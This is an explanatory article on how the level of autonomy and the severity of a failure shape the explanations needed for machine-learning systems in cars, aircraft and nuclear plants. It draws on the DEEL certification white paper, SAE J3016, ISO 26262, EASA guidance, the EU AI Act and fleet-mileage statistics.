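# Levels of autonomy in safety-critical AI systems and the explanations each requires

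## What are the three levels of autonomy, and what counts as an explanation?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a railway signal or a car's brakes. Engineers increasingly want to build these systems with machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Machine learning can handle tasks that conventional programming could not, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. But nobody wrote the rules that the software follows, so when a car brakes for no visible reason, neither the driver nor the manufacturer can simply look up why.

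Engineers and regulators ask for explanations, meaning information that lets a person understand why a system acted as it did or what it will do next. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) proposed that how much explanation is needed, of what kind and for whom, depends on how much harm a failure would do and how far the system works without people. They divided the second factor, autonomy, into three levels.

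### One car, three arrangements

Suppose a car reaches a crash on a motorway, where lanes are closed and police are waving traffic towards the exit, and its software cannot work out how to continue.

In full autonomy, the system performs its function and nobody stands ready to step in. The software in a driverless car therefore has to both detect a problem and deal with it, usually by stopping somewhere out of the way. In autonomy with handover, the car has a driver who is free to look away. The software still has to detect the problem, but it can then send a takeover request, a signal that the driver should resume control. In supervised autonomy, the driver must watch the road the whole time, so they may well be the first to realise that the software has misread the scene and take the wheel without waiting for a signal.

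The arrangements differ in who has to notice a problem and who starts the transfer of control. A handover is a transfer that the system starts, and a takeover is a person resuming control, whether or not the system requested it.

The line between handover and supervision is slightly blurred, because a driver who was free to look away must still react to a burst tyre, even if no takeover request comes. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the vocabulary that car engineers know as J3016, still separates the two because reacting to a signal differs from monitoring. A person can hear a fire alarm, for example, without having been watching it. The driver in a handover car must be able to notice such a signal, but only the supervising driver has to keep watching for problems.

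Trouble often means that the car has reached the edge of its operational design domain, the conditions (such as road type, speed, weather and time of day) for which its designers built the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines, where the edge can be unclear. If the paint fades for a short stretch, the system carries on by using its map or following the car ahead, but if the paint stays missing for longer, it sends a takeover request. The driver sees the same faded paint in both cases and cannot tell from the road alone whether the system will carry on.

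When the system cannot continue and nobody takes over, the last resort is a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic action such as stopping safely. SAE International instead defines the end state, the minimal risk condition, as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on what has failed, the car may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive itself back to its depot. A fully autonomous car must be able to reach such a state by itself. A car with handover needs the driver because it may reach one where the shoulder is empty but fail elsewhere.

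### Why certification raised the question

Most contributors to the white paper work for companies that must get their machines approved. Airbus, Thales, Safran, Renault, Continental and the railway operator SNCF supplied engineers, alongside the French defence procurement agency and the aerospace laboratory ONERA. They met as the certification workgroup of DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a research programme that joins institutes in Toulouse and Montreal.

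In certification, a maker shows, often to an outside authority, that a system is safe enough to use. Existing standards, such as DO-178C for aircraft software, EN 50128 for railways and ISO 26262 for cars, were written for software whose instructions determine its behaviour. An assessor can trace a piece of that code back to the requirement it serves. In machine learning, the training data largely determine the behaviour, and no line of code corresponds to "recognise a cyclist". The workgroup considered only the easiest case, software that learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it enters service. It still found seven main challenges, including explainability, the capability to provide explanations.

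Explanation appeals to certifiers because it might restore some of the understanding that assessors have lost. Delseny and colleagues reasoned that an authority with a precise and correct account of how a model behaves could understand the design properly when judging it. But they added that nobody can guarantee such an account, and that methods for proving one correct are still lacking.

They also considered the operator, who may have to understand what a system is doing to control it well. This need depends on the level of autonomy, since a person who never uses the controls needs no help with them. They expected explanations of a fully autonomous system to matter mainly after a serious failure, when investigators look for the cause and for the scope of the failure, meaning all the situations in which the same fault would recur. An operator who receives a handover needs to understand the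 situation, the reason for the transfer and the available actions, but not the model's internal logic. A supervising driver must see instantly what the system has decided and which elements of the surroundings led to that decision.

The white paper puts a doctor who reviews a computer's diagnosis at the same level of autonomy as the supervising driver, but it requires a quite different explanation for the doctor, who must be told why the model chose this diagnosis among all the possible ones. The paper's own examples therefore show that the type of explanation depends on the time available as well as the level of autonomy, since the doctor has time to read and the driver does not.

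The white paper supports all this with engineering judgement and references to other work, and reports no experiment on whether operators do better with one type of explanation than another. It calls itself a snapshot of work in progress. It also develops the claim unevenly, with several pages on autonomy but little more than one sentence on the impact of a failure.

### What an explanation has to do

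Delseny and colleagues link explanation to understanding. In their view, a person understands a system if they can predict how it will behave without trying it. An explanation helps by completing the person's mental model, the picture of the system they reason with. The authors then name two qualities that an explanation needs.

Interpretability here means that the explanation fits what the person already knows. In much writing on machine learning, the word instead describes a model that people can read directly. For example, anybody can connect a series of pictures of a falling ball with the usual path of a falling object. Completeness means that the explanation is detailed enough for the person's goal. It covers precision, which is how much detail the person gets, and the conditions under which the explanation holds. Somebody who wants to predict where the ball will land doesn't need general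 relativity.

These qualities conflict, because the detail that makes an explanation useful for a demanding purpose also makes it hard to take in. The builders of expert systems, programs that reason with if-then rules from human specialists, faced this problem in the 1990s. A specialist could read and correct any single rule, but a decision might rest on a great many rules, and a complete list of them did not give the user the reason for the decision. Rewording the rules did not help enough. Users needed to ask what, why and how, and to explore the answers in something like a conversation.

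Machine learning models are harder to explain because they do not consist of readable rules. An engineer could recompute any of a neural network's decisions exactly from a printout of all its numbers, but the printout would not help a driver understand those decisions.

Completeness depends on the goal, though, which makes the conflict less severe. A driver who has two seconds to decide whether to brake has a narrow goal, and a box drawn around a pedestrian on the windscreen may be a complete explanation for that purpose. The same box is far from complete for an engineer who wants to know whether the network would have missed the pedestrian at dusk, but the engineer can wait a week for the answer. The difficult cases are those in which one person has a demanding goal and very little time, such as a supervising driver who wants to judge whether the car's plan for the next junction is sound.

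An explanation can also have both qualities and still be wrong. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the system's output, but in 2021 Delseny and colleagues judged that the means of producing one were not fully reliable, or not even feasible.

### Operators, developers and authorities

Since goals differ from person to person, a good explanation for one audience may be useless to another. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three.

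Operators, or "regular users," need information that they can interpret easily, with few details about how the system processed it. Developers have to check and repair the model, so they want a precise account of how its outputs depend on its inputs, even if that account is difficult to interpret. The remaining audience is authorities, who decide whether a system may enter service, and investigators, who find out what went wrong when it fails. They need enough detail to check a maker's claims, but they did not build the model and cannot take its design for granted. The white paper left some questions open, including how to investigate an accident that involves machine learning.

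An authority may also be interested in explanations meant for others. It can ask a manufacturer to demonstrate that operators understand what the system shows them, which is different from understanding the model itself.

The level of autonomy determines who can still prevent harm while the system is running. With full autonomy there is no operator, so an explanation can help only before the system enters service or after something has gone wrong. With handover or supervision, the audience for explanations includes the operator as well as the developers and authorities. A passenger in a driverless car might like to know why it has stopped, but the passenger's safety does not depend on the answer as a supervising driver's does.

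The law imposes a further, largely separate requirement. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Delseny and colleagues assumed that safety requirements for safety-critical systems would probably exceed those of transparency law, and they did not pursue the legal question further.

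### Two meanings of controllability

In the white paper, the explanation given to the operator is meant to improve controllability, which is the ability of the people involved to keep or regain control in time to avoid harm. Controllability in this broad sense depends on the person, display and machine together, so a clearer message or a longer warning can improve it. For a handover, Delseny and colleagues think it depends chiefly on whether the operator understands what the system is for, where its limits lie and what means remain for carrying on.

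Car engineers also use "controllability" as the name of a rating. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, they estimate how likely the driver or other people at risk are to avoid harm when a specific malfunction occurs in a specific situation, such as a loss of power steering in a bend. The classes run from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). C3 applies when fewer than nine in ten people would usually avoid harm. The class, together with ratings for the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises, determines how rigorous the component's development must be.

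Engineers estimate the rating at the design stage for a typical driver who is fit to drive. This made sense when the person behind the wheel was always driving. If that person has spent the last twenty minutes watching a film, whether they can recover in time depends partly on what the car communicates during the handover. In a car with no driver, only other road users are left to rate. It therefore matters which sense of "controllability" a safety document uses, because an explanation bears directly on the broad sense and only indirectly, if at all, on the class.

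### How the levels match SAE's

The best-known scale of automation for road vehicles is SAE International's J3016, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Delseny and colleagues matched part of this scale to the three levels. They cited SAE's Level 3 as a case of handover, and Tesla's Autopilot, which advises drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, as a case of supervision. The rest of the match follows from the roles SAE assigns to people at each level.

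| Level of autonomy | Who must notice a problem | Who starts the transfer of control | SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The system | Nobody needs to; the system can stop safely by itself | 4 and 5 |
| Autonomy with handover | The system, and the driver if a fault is obvious | Normally the system, by a takeover request | 3 |
| Supervised autonomy | The operator | The operator | 2 |

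The match is weakest in the bottom row. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but it cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to handle those as well as check what the system does. Supervised autonomy in the white paper also includes systems that complete the whole task and leave a person only to overrule them, like the diagnostic software, though the paper acknowledges that the word "autonomy" is debatable there.

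Levels 4 and 5 share a row because they differ only in the operational design domain. Level 4 works within set limits, and Level 5 works wherever a typically skilled driver could cope. The person on board has no role in either. Delseny and colleagues wrote in 2021 that transport technology was still too immature for full autonomy, and that authorities would allow it only with strong guarantees across a very wide range of circumstances, which sounds like Level 5. Driverless cars arrived at Level 4 instead. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation...*, uses the robotaxi company Waymo as the standard example of that level. According to SAE International, airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because so little can happen there.

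SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help, and because even the most advanced system follows its users' commands and does not govern itself. Both objections are fair. In the three-level scheme, "autonomy" refers only to how work is divided between the system and the people around it, and does not imply self-government.

The current edition of J3016 dates from 30 April 2021, a month after the white paper, so Delseny and colleagues used an older one. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support among the main changes. The international standards body ISO publishes an equivalent text. In September 2026, the British catalogue entry for it, BSI's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*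 (2021), still listed it as current but under review. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to DIN's entry under the same title.

Regulators have adopted a similar division. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules passed Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, along with a parallel global technical regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, in *The UN GTR for ADS*, reports that the new rules separate systems that need a person ready to resume driving from systems that do not. If that person fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state, which SAE's Level 3 does not guarantee. If AUTOCRYPT's summary is right, a handover car that complies with the UN rules is somewhat closer to full autonomy than the table suggests, and it matters less whether the driver understands the takeover request the first time.

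SAE's levels are hard to use for explanation mainly because they record what the manufacturer intended. A Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. A Level 4 prototype with a test driver at the wheel stays at Level 4, although the test driver needs the same information as any other supervising operator. The level also depends on which feature is running, and one car may have several. On a single trip, a driver might supervise the cruise control, let a traffic-jam system do all the driving, and take over again when the queue clears. What the driver needs to know changes each time, because it depends on what he or she is actually doing, regardless of the level the manufacturer assigned.

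## How does the impact of a failure set the bar?

Safety engineers graded failures by the harm they could cause long before aircraft and cars used machine learning. The more severe the harm, the rarer the failure has to be and the more evidence the maker has to produce. Delseny and colleagues built on this practice when they made explanation depend on the impact of a failure. But aviation and the car industry grade failures differently, mainly in how they account for the people who might prevent the harm.

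### Aviation's severity classes

Early in a design, engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or malfunctioned. As Delseny and colleagues describe, the severity of the consequences determines the architecture, such as whether a function needs a duplicate, and the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from E up to A. Official guidance for large aeroplanes also sets a maximum probability for each class of failure.

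| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
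| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of those accidents to failures of aircraft systems. For new designs to do no worse, all their system failures together could cause at most one serious accident in ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

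These rates suit parts that wear out or break at random. Software does neither, since a programming mistake produces the same wrong result every time the same conditions arise. Engineers therefore don't give software errors a failure rate and rely instead on the DAL, which determines how rigorous the software's development must be. The software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A, 26 for Level D and none for Level E. Many of those objectives fit machine learning badly because nobody wrote its behaviour down. Testing alone can also hardly show that a failure happens only once in a billion hours.

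An engineer who assigns a failure to a class is also predicting what the crew will notice and do. A failure that could be catastrophic if nobody corrected it may count as minor or major if pilots can easily correct it.

Boeing's 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people, shows what can happen when that prediction is wrong. The aircraft had a conventional program called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The rating therefore depended on the pilots' understanding, but their manual did not describe MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator trials also left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off when it triggered MCAS.

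### How car engineers reach an integrity level

In the car industry, ISO 26262 explicitly includes the human contribution by requiring controllability as one of three ratings for each malfunction in a given driving situation.

Severity (S) runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are fatal or the victim may not survive. Exposure (E) describes how often the car is in a given situation. E4 means more than 10% of its operating time, E3 means 1% to 10%, E2 means less than 1%, and E1 covers situations that most drivers hardly ever meet. Controllability (C) is the share of drivers or other people involved who would usually avoid the harm. C1 means at least 99%, C2 means at least 90%, and C3 means less than 90%.

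Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Below A, the standard requires only the manufacturer's ordinary quality management (QM).

Suppose a fault in a lane-keeping system turns the steering on a motorway. At that speed the car could hit a barrier or another vehicle, so engineers would rate the severity S3. If cars of this kind spend more than a tenth of their operating time on motorways, the exposure is E4. The integrity level then depends on controllability, as the S3 part of the standard's table shows.

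| Exposure, at severity S3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

The fault is rated ASIL B if almost every driver can hold the car in its lane, ASIL C if only nine in ten can, and ASIL D if fewer can.

Throughout the table, a total of 7 across the three digits gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. One step of controllability therefore offsets one step of severity. A motorway fault that could kill, but that almost everybody would correct, gets the same letter as an equally common fault that causes light injuries and many people could not avoid.

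The letter determines the standard's target for random hardware failures, which is below 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL C and below 10⁻⁸ at ASIL D. A carmaker that can defend C1 instead of C3 for the steering fault saves a great deal of work, so the quality of the evidence for the rating matters.

That evidence is often weak. If engineers test 20 drivers and all of them cope, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of drivers would, because with a true success rate of 86%, all 20 would still cope about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Guidance in ISO 26262 accepts such a result in support of C2, although it falls slightly short of 90%. To show 99% with the same confidence, the engineers would need to test 299 drivers without a failure. Few manufacturers can do this for every hazard, so they generally rely on expert judgement for C1.

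### When the design counts on a person

Engineers "take credit for the driver" when they assume that the driver will prevent some of the harm. The standard limits this credit by requiring them to rate the hazard as if the system had no safety mechanisms of its own, so a carmaker can't improve the C rating by promising a good warning message. Engineers consider the warning at the next stage, when they decide how to control the hazard. If their plan needs the driver to act, they have to specify the action and the means of carrying it out.

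The safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, then includes whatever the driver must understand in order to act. In the steering example, the driver has to feel the pull, recognise it as a fault and know that turning the wheel overrides it. Recognising the fault is the easiest step to overlook. A driver who thinks the car is avoiding an obstacle may let it continue, and the manufacturer's argument then fails even though the driver was physically able to override the steering.

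The level of autonomy changes how far a safety assessment can rely on the driver to control a failure. In supervised autonomy, the driver is watching the road, which may well justify a rating of C1 or C2 for a gentle pull to one side. In autonomy with handover, the driver may be watching a film. A takeover request is little use against a steering fault that puts the car into the barrier within a second or two, so C3 is the safer assumption. In full autonomy there is no driver, and people in other cars can't do much about the fault either. The same fault therefore rises from ASIL B or C to ASIL D, even though the steering hasn't changed. The manufacturer has to replace the driver as a safeguard with something technical, such as a second steering motor.

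ASIL ratings address malfunctions, but a neural network can overlook a pedestrian even when every component works as designed, because it never learned to recognise a person in that position. The industry handles such cases under a companion standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. As Delseny and colleagues explain, the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the designers know about them. It aims to reduce the unsafe scenarios, including those nobody has thought of. An ASIL D label on a perception system therefore shows how carefully engineers developed it against malfunctions, but not whether it detects pedestrians reliably.

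### Where aviation keeps machine learning out

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, at first excluded machine learning from systems whose failure would be most dangerous. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, tells companies what the agency expects before formal rules exist. In aircraft, the agency would initially accept models trained on labelled examples only if none of their components needed DAL A or B. It set similar limits for air traffic management. Unsupervised learning, in which a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data, was allowed no higher than DAL D.

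EASA said it set the limit because it had little operational experience with its own guidance, and because nobody had yet settled how a company could meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. One of these objectives concerns generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data it learned from. EASA promised to revisit its limit as experience grew.

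Aircraft engineers can normally develop a component to a lower level if an independent component protects against its errors. Issue 2 also rules this out for components that contain machine learning. Otherwise, a company might have put a model into a critical function by giving it a conventional backup and developing the model to a lower level.

EASA accepts that engineers may never fully understand how a "black box" model works. For that case, it suggests a monitor that watches the model's output and switches to a traditional backup system when something looks wrong. The more critical the function and the more authority the AI has, the greater the need for this protection. EASA allows it only to make up for gaps in explanation and in the evidence about learning, and companies must still complete the basic safety assessment.

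EASA treats criticality and authority separately because a system with very little authority can still be dangerous. An AI that sharpens the pilot's view of the runway makes no decisions, but it could contribute to a crash if it showed the runway in the wrong place.

Later proposals keep the limit in principle. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI. In *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation training article from Halldale, the agency describes its framework as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and says it bars safety-related models from learning while in service. A second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as its expected date. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the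 Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for each domain.

EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. According to a blog commentary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it would also let an EASA board lower the required assurance level by one step if a company can show that its AI has a net safety benefit, meaning that it makes operations safer overall. The board could not do so for the most catastrophic failures or go below a fixed floor.

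This would relax the 2024 ban on reductions, and it could matter most just above the old ceiling, where one step down takes a component from DAL B to C. It would also take into account the accidents a system prevents when it works, which severity classes leave out because they record only what happens when it fails.

### Consequence and autonomy in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators arrived at nearly the same two factors as the white paper. In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They judge an application by the consequence of an AI failure and the AI's degree of autonomy, and expect the greatest care where both are high. The document's principles are not binding.

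Considering autonomy and impact together is useful because either can mislead on its own. Software that sorts maintenance records without supervision has a lot of autonomy, but a mistake may waste only some staff time. Software that advises an operator during a reactor fault has little autonomy, but bad advice could contribute to a serious accident. The operator's ability to reject that advice is a safeguard, so the operator needs to see what the advice is based on. If the same software controlled the reactor directly, the plant would lose that safeguard and need others that work even when the AI is wrong.

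The regulators base those barriers on established nuclear engineering, which uses several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to a release of radiation. Nuclear designers keep the other layers even when the operator is capable, whereas in the ISO 26262 table each step of better human control can offset a step of higher severity.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns part of this reasoning into law. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

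Article 13 requires a provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation or professional that uses it, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. The article does not create a general right to know why a model produced a particular result. A private motorist does not count as a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

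Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system safely. The oversight measures must fit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use, which are close to the white paper's two factors.

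Cars and aircraft fall largely outside these articles. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act, and those laws cover motor vehicles, railways, marine equipment and part of civil aviation. The laws on medical devices were in Section A when the legislature adopted the Act, so the duties applied directly to a hospital's diagnostic software.

The requirements can still affect transport indirectly. Articles 102 to 109 amend the transport laws so that the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future technical rules about AI safety components. Article 108 does this for aviation, and Articles 107 and 109 do it for cars. Although Annex I mentions only unmanned aircraft, Article 108 also covers airworthiness in general and air traffic management. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to these requirements. Because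 "take into account" leaves the rule-makers plenty of freedom, a carmaker can't tell from Article 13 or 14 what its eventual duties will be.

The timetable has also changed. Most high-risk provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to a Council of the EU document. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to amendments in June 2026. These moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (THEMIS 5.0, 2026) covers rules that took effect on 2 December 2026 and are separate from these duties. For cars and aircraft, the requirements apply when the sector's own rules adopt them.

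### Do graver failures always call for more explanation?

It seems natural that worse failures should require fuller explanations. Investigators need a far more detailed account of a crash that kills two hundred people than of a false alarm. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association argues that a system is unsuitable for safety-critical work in aviation if nobody can understand or trace its inputs, processing and decisions. If we can't tell why a system works, we can't be sure that it will keep working in situations its makers didn't test.

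Regulators often respond to graver consequences by allowing less reliance on AI. EASA did not let companies obtain a DAL A approval by providing a better explanation. Delseny and colleagues reported in 2021 that the European railway software standard accepted AI only at the lowest safety integrity level and did not recommend it at any higher one. A company that wants to automate a more critical function under such rules has to use conventional software or keep the AI's part in it small.

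Some companies change the kind of AI instead. EASA observed in 2024 that high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based systems, which reason from facts and rules that people can inspect. Delseny and colleagues report a related argument that if researchers had a sufficiently complete causal model of what a neural network does, that model might well replace the network. On this view, requiring a full explanation of a critical function partly means requiring a different design.

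Independent checking can also replace explanation. EASA (2026) told aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific that an AI tool may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without this check, the tool has to meet a standard that matches the risk. An engineer who can verify a proposed design by conventional calculation doesn't need to know how the AI produced it. This works only when the check can be done in the time available, which is rarely possible when a car brakes automatically.

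Some systems must act too fast for an operator to use an explanation. An airbag has to fire within a few hundredths of a second, so the driver has no time for one, even though failing to fire or firing at the wrong time can kill. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for medical-device specialists, makes a similar case about a machine-learning robot for eye surgery. A surgeon may be too slow and too unsure of the robot's state to intervene well, so it may be safer to take the surgeon out of the loop. Supervision would then consist of continuous oversight and periodic reviews of patient outcomes. The reviewers would need detailed records, but the person in the operating room would need very little explanation.

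The white paper's claim therefore holds best for developers, authorities and investigators, who need a more detailed account as the possible harm grows. Even for them, an explanation is only one kind of evidence, and a plausible but wrong one could give an authority false confidence.

When a failure would have more serious consequences, explanations for operators mainly need stronger evidence that they work. Suppose a carmaker's safety case first assumes that 90% of drivers will respond correctly to a warning, but later needs 99% because the fault is found to be deadlier. A longer warning might well make things worse because drivers would take more time to read it. The carmaker needs a warning that almost nobody misunderstands, and a test with hundreds of drivers instead of twenty to show it.

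## What must be explained when no human is ready to intervene?

When a car is driving fully autonomously, nobody on board can use an explanation to prevent a crash. A pedestrian may want to know whether the car is about to move, and a police officer may want it to move, but neither can correct the software's interpretation of the road in the second before a crash.

That leaves explanations for use before approval and after a failure. Before approval, they can reveal that a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. Delseny and colleagues mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If the test photographs also showed wolves in snow, the classifier would pass. To find the fault, somebody would have to check which part of the picture it relied on. A pedestrian detector that relied on zebra crossings would have the same weakness, and engineers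 would want to find it before the cars are on the road.

### Root cause and scope

Delseny and colleagues expect explanations after a crash to help investigators find the root cause and engineers repair the system. Data scientists need to know what went wrong in the algorithm, and specialists in driving or flying can contribute if someone can describe the cause in their terms. The company must also show that its fix works. But the white paper gives most weight to establishing the scope of the failure.

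Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat at dusk. The root cause might be that the detector assigned a low probability to the shape being a person, so the planning software ignored it. The scope of the fault is every other situation in which this would happen, and it determines what the company should do next. The cars could perhaps stay in service during the day if the fault affects only yellow raincoats at dusk, but they should probably all stop if it affects anyone in loose clothing. Scope matters less when a human driver makes a mistake, because a bad habit is confined to one person, whereas thousands of cars may run identical software.

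In conventional software, an engineer can often tell from the code when a fault will occur. For example, one line might make the car ignore any object that the radar places closer than half a metre, because an older radar produced false echoes at that range. The fault then recurs whenever, and only when, the radar reports a distance below half a metre. The engineer can change the line, search the program for similar ones and trace which functions use the result. Large programs are rarely this simple, but someone still wrote the conditions into the code.

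Training adjusts a neural network's numbers to fit all the examples together, so nobody chooses the conditions under which it fails, and there is no line of code about raincoats for engineers to read. They can investigate these conditions from outside by changing one property of the picture at a time until the network detects the pedestrian. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten properties, such as light, rain, posture and coat colour, with five values each, give almost ten million combinations (5¹⁰). The network may also be responding to a texture that nobody thought to include.

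Mathematical proof is of limited help. For some networks, engineers can prove local robustness, meaning that the network gives the same output for a given input x and every input x′ with ‖x − x′‖ < δ. For images, this distance usually measures how much the pixel values differ, so the proof covers only images nearly identical to the original. It doesn't cover an image of the same pedestrian two steps to the left, because the pixel values are very different. Delseny and colleagues point out that the analyst has to choose the measure of similarity, and that a good one is very difficult to design for inputs with so many dimensions.

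### Can enough driving replace explanation?

One could reply that society has never asked for such explanations from human drivers. An examiner watches a learner drive for less than an hour, without examining how the learner's brain works. If a fleet of robotaxis has driven a very long way and injured fewer people than human drivers would have, that is evidence of safety even if nobody understands the network. For example, Waymo said in a statement in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) that it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

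This argument works well for common kinds of harm. Human drivers injure pedestrians often enough for a large fleet's record to show a big difference, and no analysis of a neural network could establish a figure like Waymo's. But for rare failures, even a large fleet doesn't drive enough to show whether it does better than human drivers.

Suppose a certain failure happens at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). As with the 20 test drivers in the previous section, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing no failures would be only 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. To show that a failure happens at most once in a billion hours, a company therefore needs about three billion hours without one.

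Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The table shows how long that fleet would need if every car drove day and night. The aviation and car standards apply these rates to particular failures or to hardware, so the rates are only rough comparisons here.

| Highest acceptable rate per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time for 4,488 cars driving non-stop |
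|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | 30 million | 9 months |
| 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 300 million | 7.6 years |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 3 billion | 76 years |

Government Technology reported that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is five million hours. Even if a particular failure had never happened in that time, its rate could be as high as six in ten million hours, or 600 times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure. Measured by distance, the bound is three failures per 100 million miles. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a clean record over that distance could not show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. A single failure would raise the three billion hours required in the last row of the table to about 4.7 billion.

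The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. But companies keep changing it, and each change puts the earlier hours in doubt unless engineers can put bounds on its effects. They may be able to show that a new door-locking program can't affect the brakes. Retraining a network, however, can change every number in it, and a network that has learned to recognise yellow raincoats may have become slightly worse at recognising cyclists.

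Companies can reduce this doubt by running the new software on recordings of earlier drives. Much of the old evidence still applies where the software makes the same decisions as before, but the company has to explain why any other decisions changed. The recordings also can't show how other road users would have reacted to a different decision.

Within weeks of Waymo reaching 100 million miles, its cars began driving past stopped school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 caused the fault, according to the company's account in the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The first 100 million miles could not have revealed the fault because the cars did not yet have that software.

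### What the system has to record

Investigators can explain a failure only if the right data survive. EASA's 2024 concept paper puts explanations for developers and for analysis after operation under AI assurance, separate from explanations for the end user, which it puts under human factors.

Under EASA's objective EXP-09, a company should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user. Objective EXP-08 adds the results from runtime monitors, which check during operation whether the AI's inputs and outputs are reliable. The recording should therefore show whether the system was inside its operational design domain, whether its outputs stayed within their expected limits and how confident it was in them. EASA wants this data for routine safety monitoring as well as accident investigation. It wrote these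 objectives for AI that assists or works with people, but they matter at least as much in full autonomy, where investigators have no pilot to interview.

The UN's new rules for road vehicles require a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which AUTOCRYPT describes as recording operational data around safety-related events for later analysis. An earlier UN rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation No. 157, already required a recorder of the same name. That recorder essentially logs the times of events, such as when the system switched on, sent a takeover request or began an emergency manoeuvre. The log can show whether the driver or the software was in control, but not why the software misjudged the road.

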